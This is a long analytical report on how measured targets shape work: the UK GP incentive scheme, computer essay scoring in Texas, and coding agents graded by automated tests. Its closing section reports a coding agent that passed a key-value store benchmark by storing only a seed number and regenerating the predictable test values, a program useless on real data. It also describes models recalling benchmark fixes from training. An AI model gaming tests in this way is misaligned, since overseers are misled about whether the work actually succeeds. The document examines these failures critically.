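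The three-year figures depend heavily on the assumption that care would have kept improving at the same rate without the payments. National guidelines, clinical audits and better computers had been raising standards for years. The share of diabetic patients with a recorded cholesterol test, for example, rose from 57% in 2000–01 to 76% in 2002–03, and reached 93% in 2006–07. Doran and colleagues had projected 96% for that last year. Testing probably fell short because few untested patients were left, though the comparison makes it look as if the payments slightly reduced testing. Ho and colleagues left out indicators whose projections passed 100%, but they warn that the same ceiling may still make the scheme look less effective than it was.

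In an earlier study, Campbell and colleagues (2009) reviewed case notes from 42 English practices at two dates before the scheme and two after. Recorded care for asthma and diabetes improved faster in the scheme's first year than before it, but care for coronary heart disease did not. None of the three improved further between the first year and the third, which Campbell and colleagues also attributed to a ceiling effect.

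Evidence on whether the scheme improved patients' health is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite a national study of emergency admissions that good primary care can often prevent. By the third year, admissions for conditions in the scheme had fallen by 7.7% relative to those for conditions outside it, although other policies also aimed to reduce these admissions. Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared UK deaths from conditions the scheme covered with deaths in a matched set of other countries and found that UK mortality had not fallen faster than expected. A large early effect on survival is therefore unlikely, but a small one would be hard to detect in national death rates, which depend on many things besides family doctors.

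### What happened when payments stopped

Removing payments gives cleaner evidence, because recorded care had levelled off by then and researchers did not have to guess how far it would have risen. Minchin and colleagues (2018) compared 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 with six that kept them, using practice data from 2010 to 2017. Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, report that among patients with serious mental illness, checks of body mass index fell sharply as soon as the payment ended, while checks of blood pressure and alcohol use, which still earned points, barely changed. They also studied what happened when the payment for body mass index checks returned, and they conclude that the payments caused the changes.

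Scotland abolished the payments in 2016. In *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) compared Scottish practices with nearly 8,000 in England, where the scheme continued. The last column of the table draws partly on their results.

Recorded care fell after payments stopped, but it is less clear how much actual care fell. Practices had rarely recorded advice about pregnancy for women with epilepsy before it earned points. When the points were removed, some doctors may have kept giving the advice but stopped recording it. Changes in recording also affect intermediate outcomes. If a practice takes fewer readings, its percentage of patients with controlled blood pressure falls even if nobody's blood pressure has changed. Treatments, which doctors can't easily prescribe without leaving a record, fell by less than three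 percentage points. This suggests that a good part of the larger falls in other indicators came from practices recording less.

### Care that earned no points

Economists would expect the scheme to worsen care that it didn't cover, because in their multitasking model, paying for one task draws effort away from others. Doran and colleagues tested this with the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices. They followed 42 activities, 23 in the scheme and 19 outside it, and projected each one forward from its trend between 2000 and 2003.

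In the first year, the unpaid activities stayed close to their projections. By the third year, unpaid measurements, such as blood tests, were 5.6 points below projection and unpaid prescribing was 1.7 points below. Practices still took most of these measurements more often than before. They had recorded blood glucose for 46% of patients with high blood pressure in 2002–03 and for 78% in 2006–07, but the projection was 91%. The shortfall is therefore relative to a steep projection, and may partly reflect the same ceiling that affected paid care. One unpaid activity, weighing patients with osteoarthritis, finished well above its projection.

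Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and the predictions were close. But the scheme began everywhere at once, so they had no practices outside it for comparison. Campbell and colleagues' case notes give the finding some support, as they show that by 2007 aspects of care that earned no incentive payment had declined for patients with asthma or heart disease.

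Campbell and colleagues also surveyed patients and found a decline in continuity of care. In general practice this usually means relational continuity, which the 2026 review *Continuity of care in UK primary care* defines as an ongoing therapeutic relationship between a patient and a health professional. A doctor who has known a patient for ten years may notice changes that a stranger with the complete medical record might miss, such as the patient losing weight or no longer mentioning their husband.

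The decline was statistically significant but small. *The impact of remuneration, extrinsic and intrinsic incentives*, a scoping review, summarises a related survey covering 2003 to 2007, in which patients reported no significant change in communication, coordination or overall satisfaction but found it harder to get an appointment with their usual doctor. The scheme may have contributed by moving routine care of long-term conditions from doctors to nurses. But the same 2004 contract also let practices give up responsibility for nights and weekends, and no study has cleanly separated the effects of the two changes.

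How much patients lost is also uncertain. *Progress with relationship continuity 2012, a British perspective* cites Canadian research in which patients who saw the same doctor for more than 75% of their visits were less likely to go into hospital for conditions that primary care can manage. Continuity may have kept them well, or healthier patients may have found it easier to stay with one doctor.

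The scheme left out continuity of care even though it can be counted. *Is continuity of primary care declining in England?* (Tammes, Morris and colleagues, 2021) studied it with an annual national survey that asks patients whether they have a preferred doctor and how often they see that doctor. The extraction service reads only the practice's records, so it doesn't capture patients' answers.

### The template in the consulting room

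Practices adapted their software so that on-screen templates prompted staff for each item that earned points. They also invited patients with long-term conditions to special review appointments to complete the templates. Martin Roland and Stephen Campbell, quoted in PNHP's *Successes and failures of pay for performance in the United Kingdom*, wrote that practitioners resented the constant reminders, which made consultations more biomedical and left less attention for patients' own concerns.

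For *How QOF is shaping primary care review consultations* (2013), Chew-Graham, Hunter and colleagues recorded review appointments at six practices in north-west England. They played parts of the recordings back to patients and staff in separate interviews, and interviewed the patients again three months later. In 27 consultations, they found a mismatch between what the patient raised and how the doctor or nurse responded.

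One woman said that stress from her divorce was making her asthma worse. The nurse agreed that stress was a trigger, then went back to urging her to take her medication. In another appointment, a man seemed confused about how to arrange his blood tests, possibly because of memory problems. The doctor sent him to the receptionist and carried on with the template. Two doctors set the template aside, one for a patient worried about cancer and the other for a man whose relative had died. No nurse did, perhaps because the doctors employ them and they feel less free to depart from the scheme.

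The study was small: 33 of the 39 practices invited declined, and only 34 patients took part. It also has no recordings from before 2004, so doctors may have missed just as many hints then. Its more distinctive finding is that, over the three months, patients came to see the reviews as irrelevant to living with their illness and expected less from them. Staff still called the appointment a review of the patient's condition, and one doctor defended it as "holistic" care. This resembles silent redefinition, but only among some of the people involved, because many practice staff told other researchers that the indicators were drawing attention away from patients' concerns.

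Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, studied Tower Hamlets in east London, where local health officials let practices swap the national scheme for one meant to encourage more holistic care, with no loss of income. Of the 36 practices, 29 switched. Their results on the national indicators dropped slightly, but those indicators don't measure whether care became more holistic.

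### The scheme since 2025

In 2025 NHS England retired 32 indicators worth 212 points, according to *Annex B*, a guide by the software supplier Primary Care IT. Nineteen had paid practices for keeping disease registers, which was routine by then. Six had paid them for taking part in quality improvement projects, one of the few parts of the scheme that did not depend on counting patients. NHS England moved some of the points to the remaining indicators, and its *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2025/26* (2025) lists 564 points in all.

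The 2026 changes made the scheme slightly larger again, adding 18 points for a total of 582 across 43 indicators. Pulse's *GP contract to include QOF ‘refinements’ and additional points worth £25m* puts the cost of the extra points at about £25 million. NHS England imposed the changes after the doctors' negotiating committee rejected that year's contract offer, according to the BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*. The scheme no longer includes the 2004 indicators on organisation and patient experience. Controlling blood pressure alone is worth up to 140 points, almost a quarter of the total.

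Some of the revisions deal with known faults in the scoring. The blood pressure targets for hypertension now leave out frail patients. Practices with low childhood vaccination rates can now earn points for improvement. A practice that raises its rate for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine at 18 months from 50% to 60% gets 5 points, but would have got none under the old rule. NHS England also warns practices not to rely on the scheme's registers alone when deciding who needs care.

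A new obesity indicator, worth 13 points, requires a recorded "shared decision-making discussion" with the patient, an offer of medication and a referral for support. The extraction service can find the code for the discussion, but someone would have to listen to the appointment, as Chew-Graham and colleagues did, to learn whether the patient had any say in the decision.

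## Student writing marked by computer

The NHS's extraction service finds only what staff have entered in standard codes. The first machines for marking school tests restricted students in a similar way. Reynold Johnson, a science teacher in Michigan, used the fact that pencil graphite conducts electricity to let a machine detect which space a student had filled in on an answer sheet. IBM hired him and released the IBM 805 in 1938. An operator inserted a sheet, and the current flowing through the correct marks moved a needle to show the score. Inventors patented optical readers in the same decade, but these became common only in the 1950s. Both kinds of machine could read only marks in fixed positions, which favoured questions that supplied the possible answers.

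Multiple-choice questions are older than these machines. Frederick Kelly used them in a Kansas reading test during the First World War, partly because teachers' marks varied widely. In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had sent copies of the same English papers to many schools, and the marks for one paper ranged from about 50 to the high 90s out of 100. A question with one right answer removed that variation, and a clerk could mark it with a stencil. Test designers had therefore already simplified marking for clerks before IBM automated it.

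Norman Frederiksen was a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams. In *The Real Test Bias* (1984), he argued that efficient tests, which are cheap to mark, replace less efficient ones, and that schools then neglect abilities that aren't tested. He had seen practical tests have the opposite effect at a wartime school for sailors who maintained naval guns. The instructors lectured and set written tests until Frederiksen introduced practical ones, such as taking a gun mechanism apart and putting it back together. Students did badly at first, then began practising on the guns. Instructors replaced much of the lecturing with practical work, although nobody had ordered a new curriculum. This account covers one school and comes from a man who took part, but it is unusually direct evidence that a test's format can change teaching.

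### How a computer marks an essay

Ellis Page, a former English teacher, began building the first essay-marking program in the 1960s. He called the qualities a reader cares about "trins" and the countable features that stand in for them "proxes". Good diction is a trin, for example, and average word length is one of its proxes. The program counted the proxes in a set of essays that people had marked, then chose weights that brought its predictions as close as possible to those marks:

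predicted mark = b₀ + b₁ × feature 1 + b₂ × feature 2 + …

The method does not require anyone to know why a feature is associated with good marks. Students who write well usually write more in the time allowed, so length may get a large weight. Padding an essay then raises its mark without improving it.

Later engines use more features and more elaborate models, but most still learn from human marks. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the engine that marks the state's school tests, known as STAAR. The engine measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with features associated with meaning. Two human readers each give an essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions, such as punctuation, and their marks are added for a maximum of ten.

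The engine imitates this arrangement. For each of the two qualities, one model learns to predict the first reader's mark and another learns to predict the second's. Each gives a probability for every possible mark, and the engine works out the probability of each total. For a total of 2, the calculation is:

P(total = 2) = P₁(0)P₂(2) + P₁(1)P₂(1) + P₁(2)P₂(0)

If both models give a 20% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of 2, the most likely total is 2, with a probability of 37%. The essay therefore gets 2.

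An essay has no answer key, so developers judge an engine by how well it agrees with people. The usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The differences are squared, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Texas wants at least 0.7 for essays, and in spring 2024 the engine reached between 0.86 and 0.92 on ideas.

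These figures are less reassuring for individual students. On tenth-grade essays, kappa for ideas was 0.87, but the engine gave exactly the same total as people for only half the essays and differed by two or more points for 12%. Human readers disagreed too, with two of them giving the same tenth-grade essay the same mark for ideas only 60% of the time. Each of the engine's models matched its own reader slightly more often. The engine succeeded by the industry's standard, but agreement can't show whether the readers rewarded the right qualities, or whether the engine arrived at their marks for similar reasons.

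### Texas and the rise in zeros

In its redesigned tests of spring 2023, Texas added an essay to the reading test in every grade from third up, and shorter written answers in several subjects. The state education agency estimated that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15–20 million a year. In December 2023 it switched to what it calls hybrid scoring, in which a computer marks every answer and people re-mark some.

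People marked about 28% of the 9.7 million written answers in the spring 2024 reading tests, and the engine alone marked the rest. The engine sent people a random sample of nearly 10%, plus answers that looked unusual or had low-confidence scores. The human markers did not see the engine's scores, and their own scores were final.

Fixed rules gave a zero to about 10% of essays, and to almost 16% in third grade, without sending them to a person. Most of these essays had eight words or fewer, or consisted mainly of text copied from the reading passage or the question. Human readers would probably have given most of them zero too, but the Texas Education Agency had told districts that trained people scored such answers in the previous round, in a letter to testing coordinators titled *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024).

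The first results alarmed schools. In December 2023, about eight in ten answers on the English II exam got zero, according to Texas AFT, a teachers' union, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the marking. The agency pointed out that many students who take the exam in December have already failed it once. That explanation did not fit Lewisville, where some students take the exam for the first time in December and the district also saw a "drastic increase" in zeros (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

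Comparing one spring with the next largely avoids the problem of retakes. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025* reports that the share of essays that got zero rose from 25% to 40% in English I and from 25% to 31% in English II. The agency blamed a new rubric. Under it, even a grammatically perfect essay gets zero if it is off-topic. Before the redesign, a student who attempted an answer got some points, and only about 5% of students got zero, according to the Dallas Observer's *Half of Dallas ISD Students Scored Zero on Writing STAAR*.

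The rubric can explain why a quarter of students got zero in spring 2023, but not why that share rose afterward, because both springs used the same rubric. The engine was introduced between them, but so was a new set of essay questions, which may have been harder.

The best evidence about the engine's role comes from the random sample, in which people and the engine marked the same essays. The table shows the percentage of essays that each gave zero for ideas, excluding those that received an automatic zero.

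| Grade | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 24 | 47 | 33 | 21 | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Engine | 26 | 18 | 38 | 27 | 20 | 19 | 28 | 21 |

People gave more zeros than the engine in every grade. So returning all these essays to human readers would have produced more zeros in 2024, unless the readers had also become stricter since 2023, which the table can't rule out.

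### What rescoring found

Districts can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. The agency charges $50 if the score stays the same, and it never lowers a score. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). At one Dallas high school, seven students' results changed from fail to pass, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English.

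The state also uses the scores to grade schools from A to F, and it can take over a district whose schools keep failing. Arlington's successful appeal over its writing scores raised the letter grades of six schools, according to CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about one for every five requests.

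A one-in-five rate of increases does not show that the engine marks too harshly. Two human readers disagree about the ideas mark on 31% to 40% of essays. If a second reading changed 40% of scores, and half of the changes were upwards, one in five would rise even if the original scores were right on average. Districts also choose which tests to send for rescoring, and have reason to pick those that look undermarked. The engine gives around three-quarters of all scores, but it had given only 58% of those that rose in 2026. This doesn't prove that the engine marks better than people, since people score the answers that are difficult to score by machine.

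Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of rescored third-grade tests rose. "What happened in third grade?" asked Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent. Ordinary disagreement between readers would not produce so many increases, or such large ones.

The state replies that districts are looking at a small and unusual selection of tests. Rescoring in 2026 changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the reading tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). But almost nobody asked for the other answers to be rescored, so the figure is weak evidence of how many scores were wrong.

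A group of districts also took the dispute to court and lost. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), Chief Justice Scott Brister of the Fifteenth Court of Appeals wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. He is correct, but the same objection applies to the state's evidence for the engine, which also consists of agreement with people.

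As of October 2026, the engine still marks most written answers. The legislature voted in 2025 to replace STAAR with three shorter tests a year, starting in the 2027–28 school year.

### Nonsense essays and differences between groups

Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, wanted to know whether an essay had to make sense to score well. In 2014, he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial scoring engines gave its essays high marks. Perelman got similar results from e-rater, the ETS engine, through a service that students used to practise for the GRE.

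Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor of ETS answered him in 2018 with a detector that identified BABEL essays almost perfectly. ETS also has a person read every GRE essay, and a candidate can't run a generator in the exam room, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary students get the wrong marks. It does show that an engine could give a high mark to an essay with no argument in it. A detector for one generator's output doesn't fix that weakness, because a student can still learn to use long words and stock phrases.

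ETS has also studied whether e-rater scores groups of test-takers differently than human readers do. Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali (2012) compared the two on GRE and TOEFL essays. Marks were very similar for most groups, with exceptions including essays from mainland China, which e-rater marked higher than people did. An engine can therefore agree closely with people overall and still consistently favour a smaller group.

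Chaitanya Ramineni and David Williamson, also at ETS, looked for the cause of the differences in a 2018 study. Human readers seemed to apply conditional rules, so a serious fault could limit the mark however good the rest of the essay was. The version of e-rater they studied added up weighted features, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. The differences did little harm to candidates' final scores because, at the time, ETS used e-rater only to check the human mark on the GRE and brought in another reader when the two marks were far apart.

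More than 30 Texas districts alleged in a lawsuit that automated marking had disproportionately affected Black students, according to the Defender Network. The state's technical report offers little support for this. Average engine and human marks on essays differed by no more than 0.04 standard deviations for each group the report examined, including Black, Latino and poorer students and those still learning English. But if the human readers were unfair to a group, an engine trained on their marks would probably be unfair in the same way, and this comparison would not reveal it.

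### Language models as markers

The Texas engine needs a large set of human marks for each question. A language model can mark an essay from a written rubric alone, which makes automated marking available to any teacher. (AI companies use the same method to grade professional work.)

In early tests, language models often marked essays differently from people. Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS reported in 2024 that GPT-4o, given no examples, marked about 13,000 American school essays almost a point lower than people did on a six-point scale. The gap was widest for Asian American students. *Can AI Grade Your Essays?* (Kathrin Seßler and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with 37 teachers on 20 German school essays, using ten criteria. OpenAI's o1 came closest to the teachers, with a correlation of 0.74 on the overall mark. The models did better on language than on the quality of content.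 Such a small sample is a weak guide to other kinds of writing, and developers have since released much stronger models than o1.

Sellers now advertise how closely their products match official scores. According to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026), CoGrader announced in November 2026 that its AI grader's marks were within one point of the official score for 98.3% of 1,764 answers on STAAR, the Texas state test. More than 100,000 teachers use the company's grader. Scoring within one point is a loose standard, because a grader that gave every student one point on the test's two-point questions would always meet it.

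A teacher who uses such a grader for practice essays gets an estimate of how the state would mark them. This is useful before an exam, but it is narrower than a judgment of how good the essays are. The teacher could easily forget the difference when the feedback arrives in seconds.

### What human markers were already doing

Long before computers scored state tests, the markers no longer knew the students or wrote comments in the margin, although critics often compare automated marking with a teacher who does both. In Texas, committees of educators choose sample answers to illustrate each mark, and temporary markers learn to apply the rubric the same way. The agency says this process has stayed the same, "with the addition of the scoring engine."

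Perelman had earlier found signs that human marking could be mechanical. When the College Board added an essay to the SAT in 2005, he examined the sample essays it published and found that length alone predicted the mark about 90% of the time. The human markers had read quickly and been told not to penalise factual errors. Agreement between markers was also already a target that people could game. Todd Farley, who worked in the American test-scoring industry for about 15 years, describes in *Making the Grades* (2009) how temporary staff hurried through students' answers and supervisors altered scores to improve the agreement figures.

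Some of the narrowing of student writing in Texas also came from the test itself. A former marker told The Austin Chronicle that 15 years earlier a student could get full credit for a fantasy story. The redesigned test requires an informational or argumentative essay that uses evidence from a reading passage. People marked the first round, so the scoring engine did not cause whatever effect this change had on imaginative writing.

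Automation often follows standardisation in this way. Test designers replaced open questions with multiple choice before IBM built a machine to mark the answers, and states trained people to apply fixed rubrics before using an engine to apply them. Standardisation makes automation possible because an engine can only learn marks that people give fairly consistently. But because the human markers were already doing a narrower job, comparing their marks with the machine's will miss most of what was lost.

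Even a hurried reader can notice that an essay is nonsense, or that an odd one is brilliant, and raise it with a supervisor. Computer scoring removed some of this human check. Texas keeps part of it by sending unusual answers to people, but far fewer people now read what students write. The number of temporary markers fell from roughly 6,000 to under 2,000, according to TechSpot's *Texas is replacing thousands of human exam scorers with AI*. The Austin Chronicle, citing the agency, reports a larger cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000.

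### Did teaching change?

The clearest change in Texas classrooms is a push for more writing, which Frederiksen would have welcomed. In KERA's *24 Dallas schools got an 'F' last year* (2024), Elizalde said that half of the new language test was writing, so Dallas would build writing into its reading lessons. The agency wanted the redesign to match good teaching, in which students write about what they have read. The engine helped make this affordable, and without it the state might have settled for more multiple-choice questions. Automated marking may therefore have increased the amount of writing in schools, while giving teachers a reason to concentrate on the kind the state marks.

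The evidence for that second effect is also only anecdotal. Teachers at Ignite 2025, a conference in Texas, could attend a session of nearly three hours on the rubric and the hybrid scoring model, according to its programme (2025). Elizalde said the district's own reviewers had given fives and sixes to essays the state had scored zero, which left her unsure how to prepare her teachers. Sarah Walker, who teaches English in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle she thought she had once used AI to score a practice essay so that students could see feedback from "who's going to be your evaluator."

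None of this shows that students now write differently. To find out, researchers would need to compare the writing that teachers set, and their comments on it, before and after the change. Even then, it would be hard to isolate the engine's effect in Texas, because the new essays, the new rubric and the engine all arrived within a year. Comparing states might work better. More than 21 use scoring engines, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, and a state that changed its marking but kept its questions and rubric would provide a fairer test.

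Teachers also have aims beyond the test, which a study of test preparation alone would miss. Last school year, Walker assigned a long research paper, though STAAR doesn't include one. Her students wrote it by hand and typed it only at the end, because she wanted to keep AI from writing it for them.

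## Coding agents judged by automated tests

An essay-marking engine predicts the mark a person would give. A grader can check software more directly, by running the program and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers wrote such checks for one another long before AI, so the companies that build coding agents, which edit files and run programs without step-by-step help, already had a huge supply of graders. Coding is among the kinds of work that best fit verifier's law and among those at which AI has improved fastest.

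### From a bug report to a pass or fail

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a shared collection of files with a record of every change. Users report bugs there as "issues". A programmer with a fix opens a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add and delete. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the proposed change (often called a patch), then merges it, asks for improvements or rejects it. Pull requests often include unit tests. For example, a test for a new function that cuts a piece out of a text might check that the function returns nothing when the text is empty.

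Maintainers want a patch that works, has adequate tests and documentation, and follows the project's conventions. They also care about maintainability, meaning how easily another programmer can later understand, repair and extend the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an estimate that maintenance makes up around 70% of the total cost of software.

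SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turned this work into something a machine could score. Its creators collected issues that 12 Python projects had already resolved, along with the pull requests that resolved them. An agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The grader then applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests, which the agent never sees:

- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once someone has fixed the issue
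- tests that passed on the old code and should still pass, to show that the patch has not broken anything else

A patch must pass every test to complete the task. Some of the original tests rejected valid fixes, and some issues were too vague to solve. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers to each. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon quoted their scores on it when they released models.

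The hidden tests mostly come from the pull request that fixed the issue. A programmer wrote them to check that particular fix, for a maintainer who would also read the code, but nobody reads the code in the benchmark. "Resolved" also has a different meaning there. On GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, it usually means that maintainers accepted a fix and closed the issue, while a model's "resolve rate" is the share of tasks on which its patch passes the tests. Researchers define the term openly, but someone who hears that a model resolves 80% of issues could easily assume the older meaning.

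### What maintainers thought of the passing patches

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how much the two meanings differ. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

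The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers reviewed the AI patches mixed with 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so a rejection didn't always mean that a patch was unfit to merge. METR adjusted its results to allow for this.

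Suppose an agent attempts 100 issues, passes the tests on 56, and the maintainers accept 21 of its patches, which is close to the average in the study. The raw gap is 35 percentage points. But if the maintainers reject about a third of patches that were good enough to merge, 21 is too low. METR adjusts for this by dividing by the human acceptance rate, which gives 21 ÷ 0.68, or about 31. The test score stays at 56 because the human patches all passed the tests, so the adjusted gap is 25 points. METR's actual average gaps were 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

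The 68% figure comes from 47 patches, so it has a margin of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for. The gap in the example would be 18 points if the true rate were 55%, and 30 points if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the acceptance rate and make the gap look larger than it is. The size of the gap is uncertain, but there is a gap at any plausible acceptance rate.

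METR sorted the rejections by their main reason, apart from a few that it could not categorise:

- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Breaking other code:** it solved the issue but damaged something else.
- **Core functionality:** it did not actually solve the issue, or had bugs.

The last two show that the tests were incomplete even as a check on whether the software worked. More tests could fix that. Code quality is separate from whether the software works, and these tests were never meant to measure it. An agent that copies the same faulty twelve lines into three files may pass every test today, but whoever corrects the fault later has to find all three copies.

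Code quality did not simply fall as newer models scored higher on tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more patches rejected for failures in core functionality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also reviewed patches for old issues, without the automatic checks they would normally have. All the patches came from one benchmark and one agent setup.

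The evidence on the trend is weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the difference was reversed. A writer on the blog Entropic Thoughts found that a flat line predicted the acceptance rates better than a rising one and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are far too few to support that conclusion.

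### The work left over after the tests pass

An earlier, smaller METR study from August 2025, described in *Research Update*, shows in more detail what the tests missed. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and judged none ready to merge.

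They looked for five kinds of failure. The table shows the percentage of patches with each one.

| Failure | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

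Passing the tests was associated with working code, as it should be, but did little to predict the results in the other four rows. Only four patches passed, too few to rule out a moderate connection with those rows.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a patch that passed the tests ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken. A patch that fails review can therefore still be useful, although finding its faults also takes time. The tasks came from a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them, and METR thinks the unfinished work helps to explain the slowdown. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the agent's work might have been good enough for someone writing a script for their own use.

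### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models caused the remaining failures. Its reasons for stopping had little to do with maintainability.

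OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious faults. Many tests required details that were not in the issue. One task asked for better diagrams from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that solved the problem with a function of another name would fail. Other tests covered work that was not in the description. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request had fixed three issues and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the agent covered only one.

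The other problem was contamination. The issues and their fixes are public, so models can be trained on them. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, it recalled in its reasoning which release of the software had introduced an option that the tests required but the description did not.

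The faulty tasks in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that could neither recall nor guess the missing details should score at most about 84%. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, November 2026) reported scores from 64.0% to 89.4% for 18 models. The top score suggests that some models now recall or guess what the tests require, which is a different skill from fixing the issue as described.

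OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged the main problem to be tests that would accept an incomplete fix.

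METR's result depends on how often tests reject valid work, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. OpenAI would expect to find more such errors in its audits because it deliberately looked at tasks on which a strong model kept failing. If the tests wrongly rejected more patches than METR's small check found, the gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat narrower than 24 points. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches partly cancel out in a benchmark's average, but an accurate average would not make the tests better at judging a particular patch.

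### The database that stored nothing

METR's agents couldn't see the tests and were not trying to exploit them. An agent that can run a test repeatedly has more opportunity to exploit it. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports such a case, which Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described at a conference in 2026. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. It made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test.

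The new version of the agent's program stored a starting number instead of the data. The benchmark generated its test values from that number by a predictable rule, so the program could recalculate each value when the benchmark read it, but it would have been useless with real data.

Stoica and his co-authors analyse the case in a paper by Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. In their notation, an evaluator *E* checks a program *P* against written requirements *R*, under assumed conditions *M*. The agent keeps revising *P* until

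*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

What people actually want is a program that fulfils their intent, *I*, in the real world, *W*. The requirement gap is the difference between *R* and *I*, and the model gap is the difference between *M* and *W*. ("Model" here means a picture of the conditions in which the program will run, not an AI model.)

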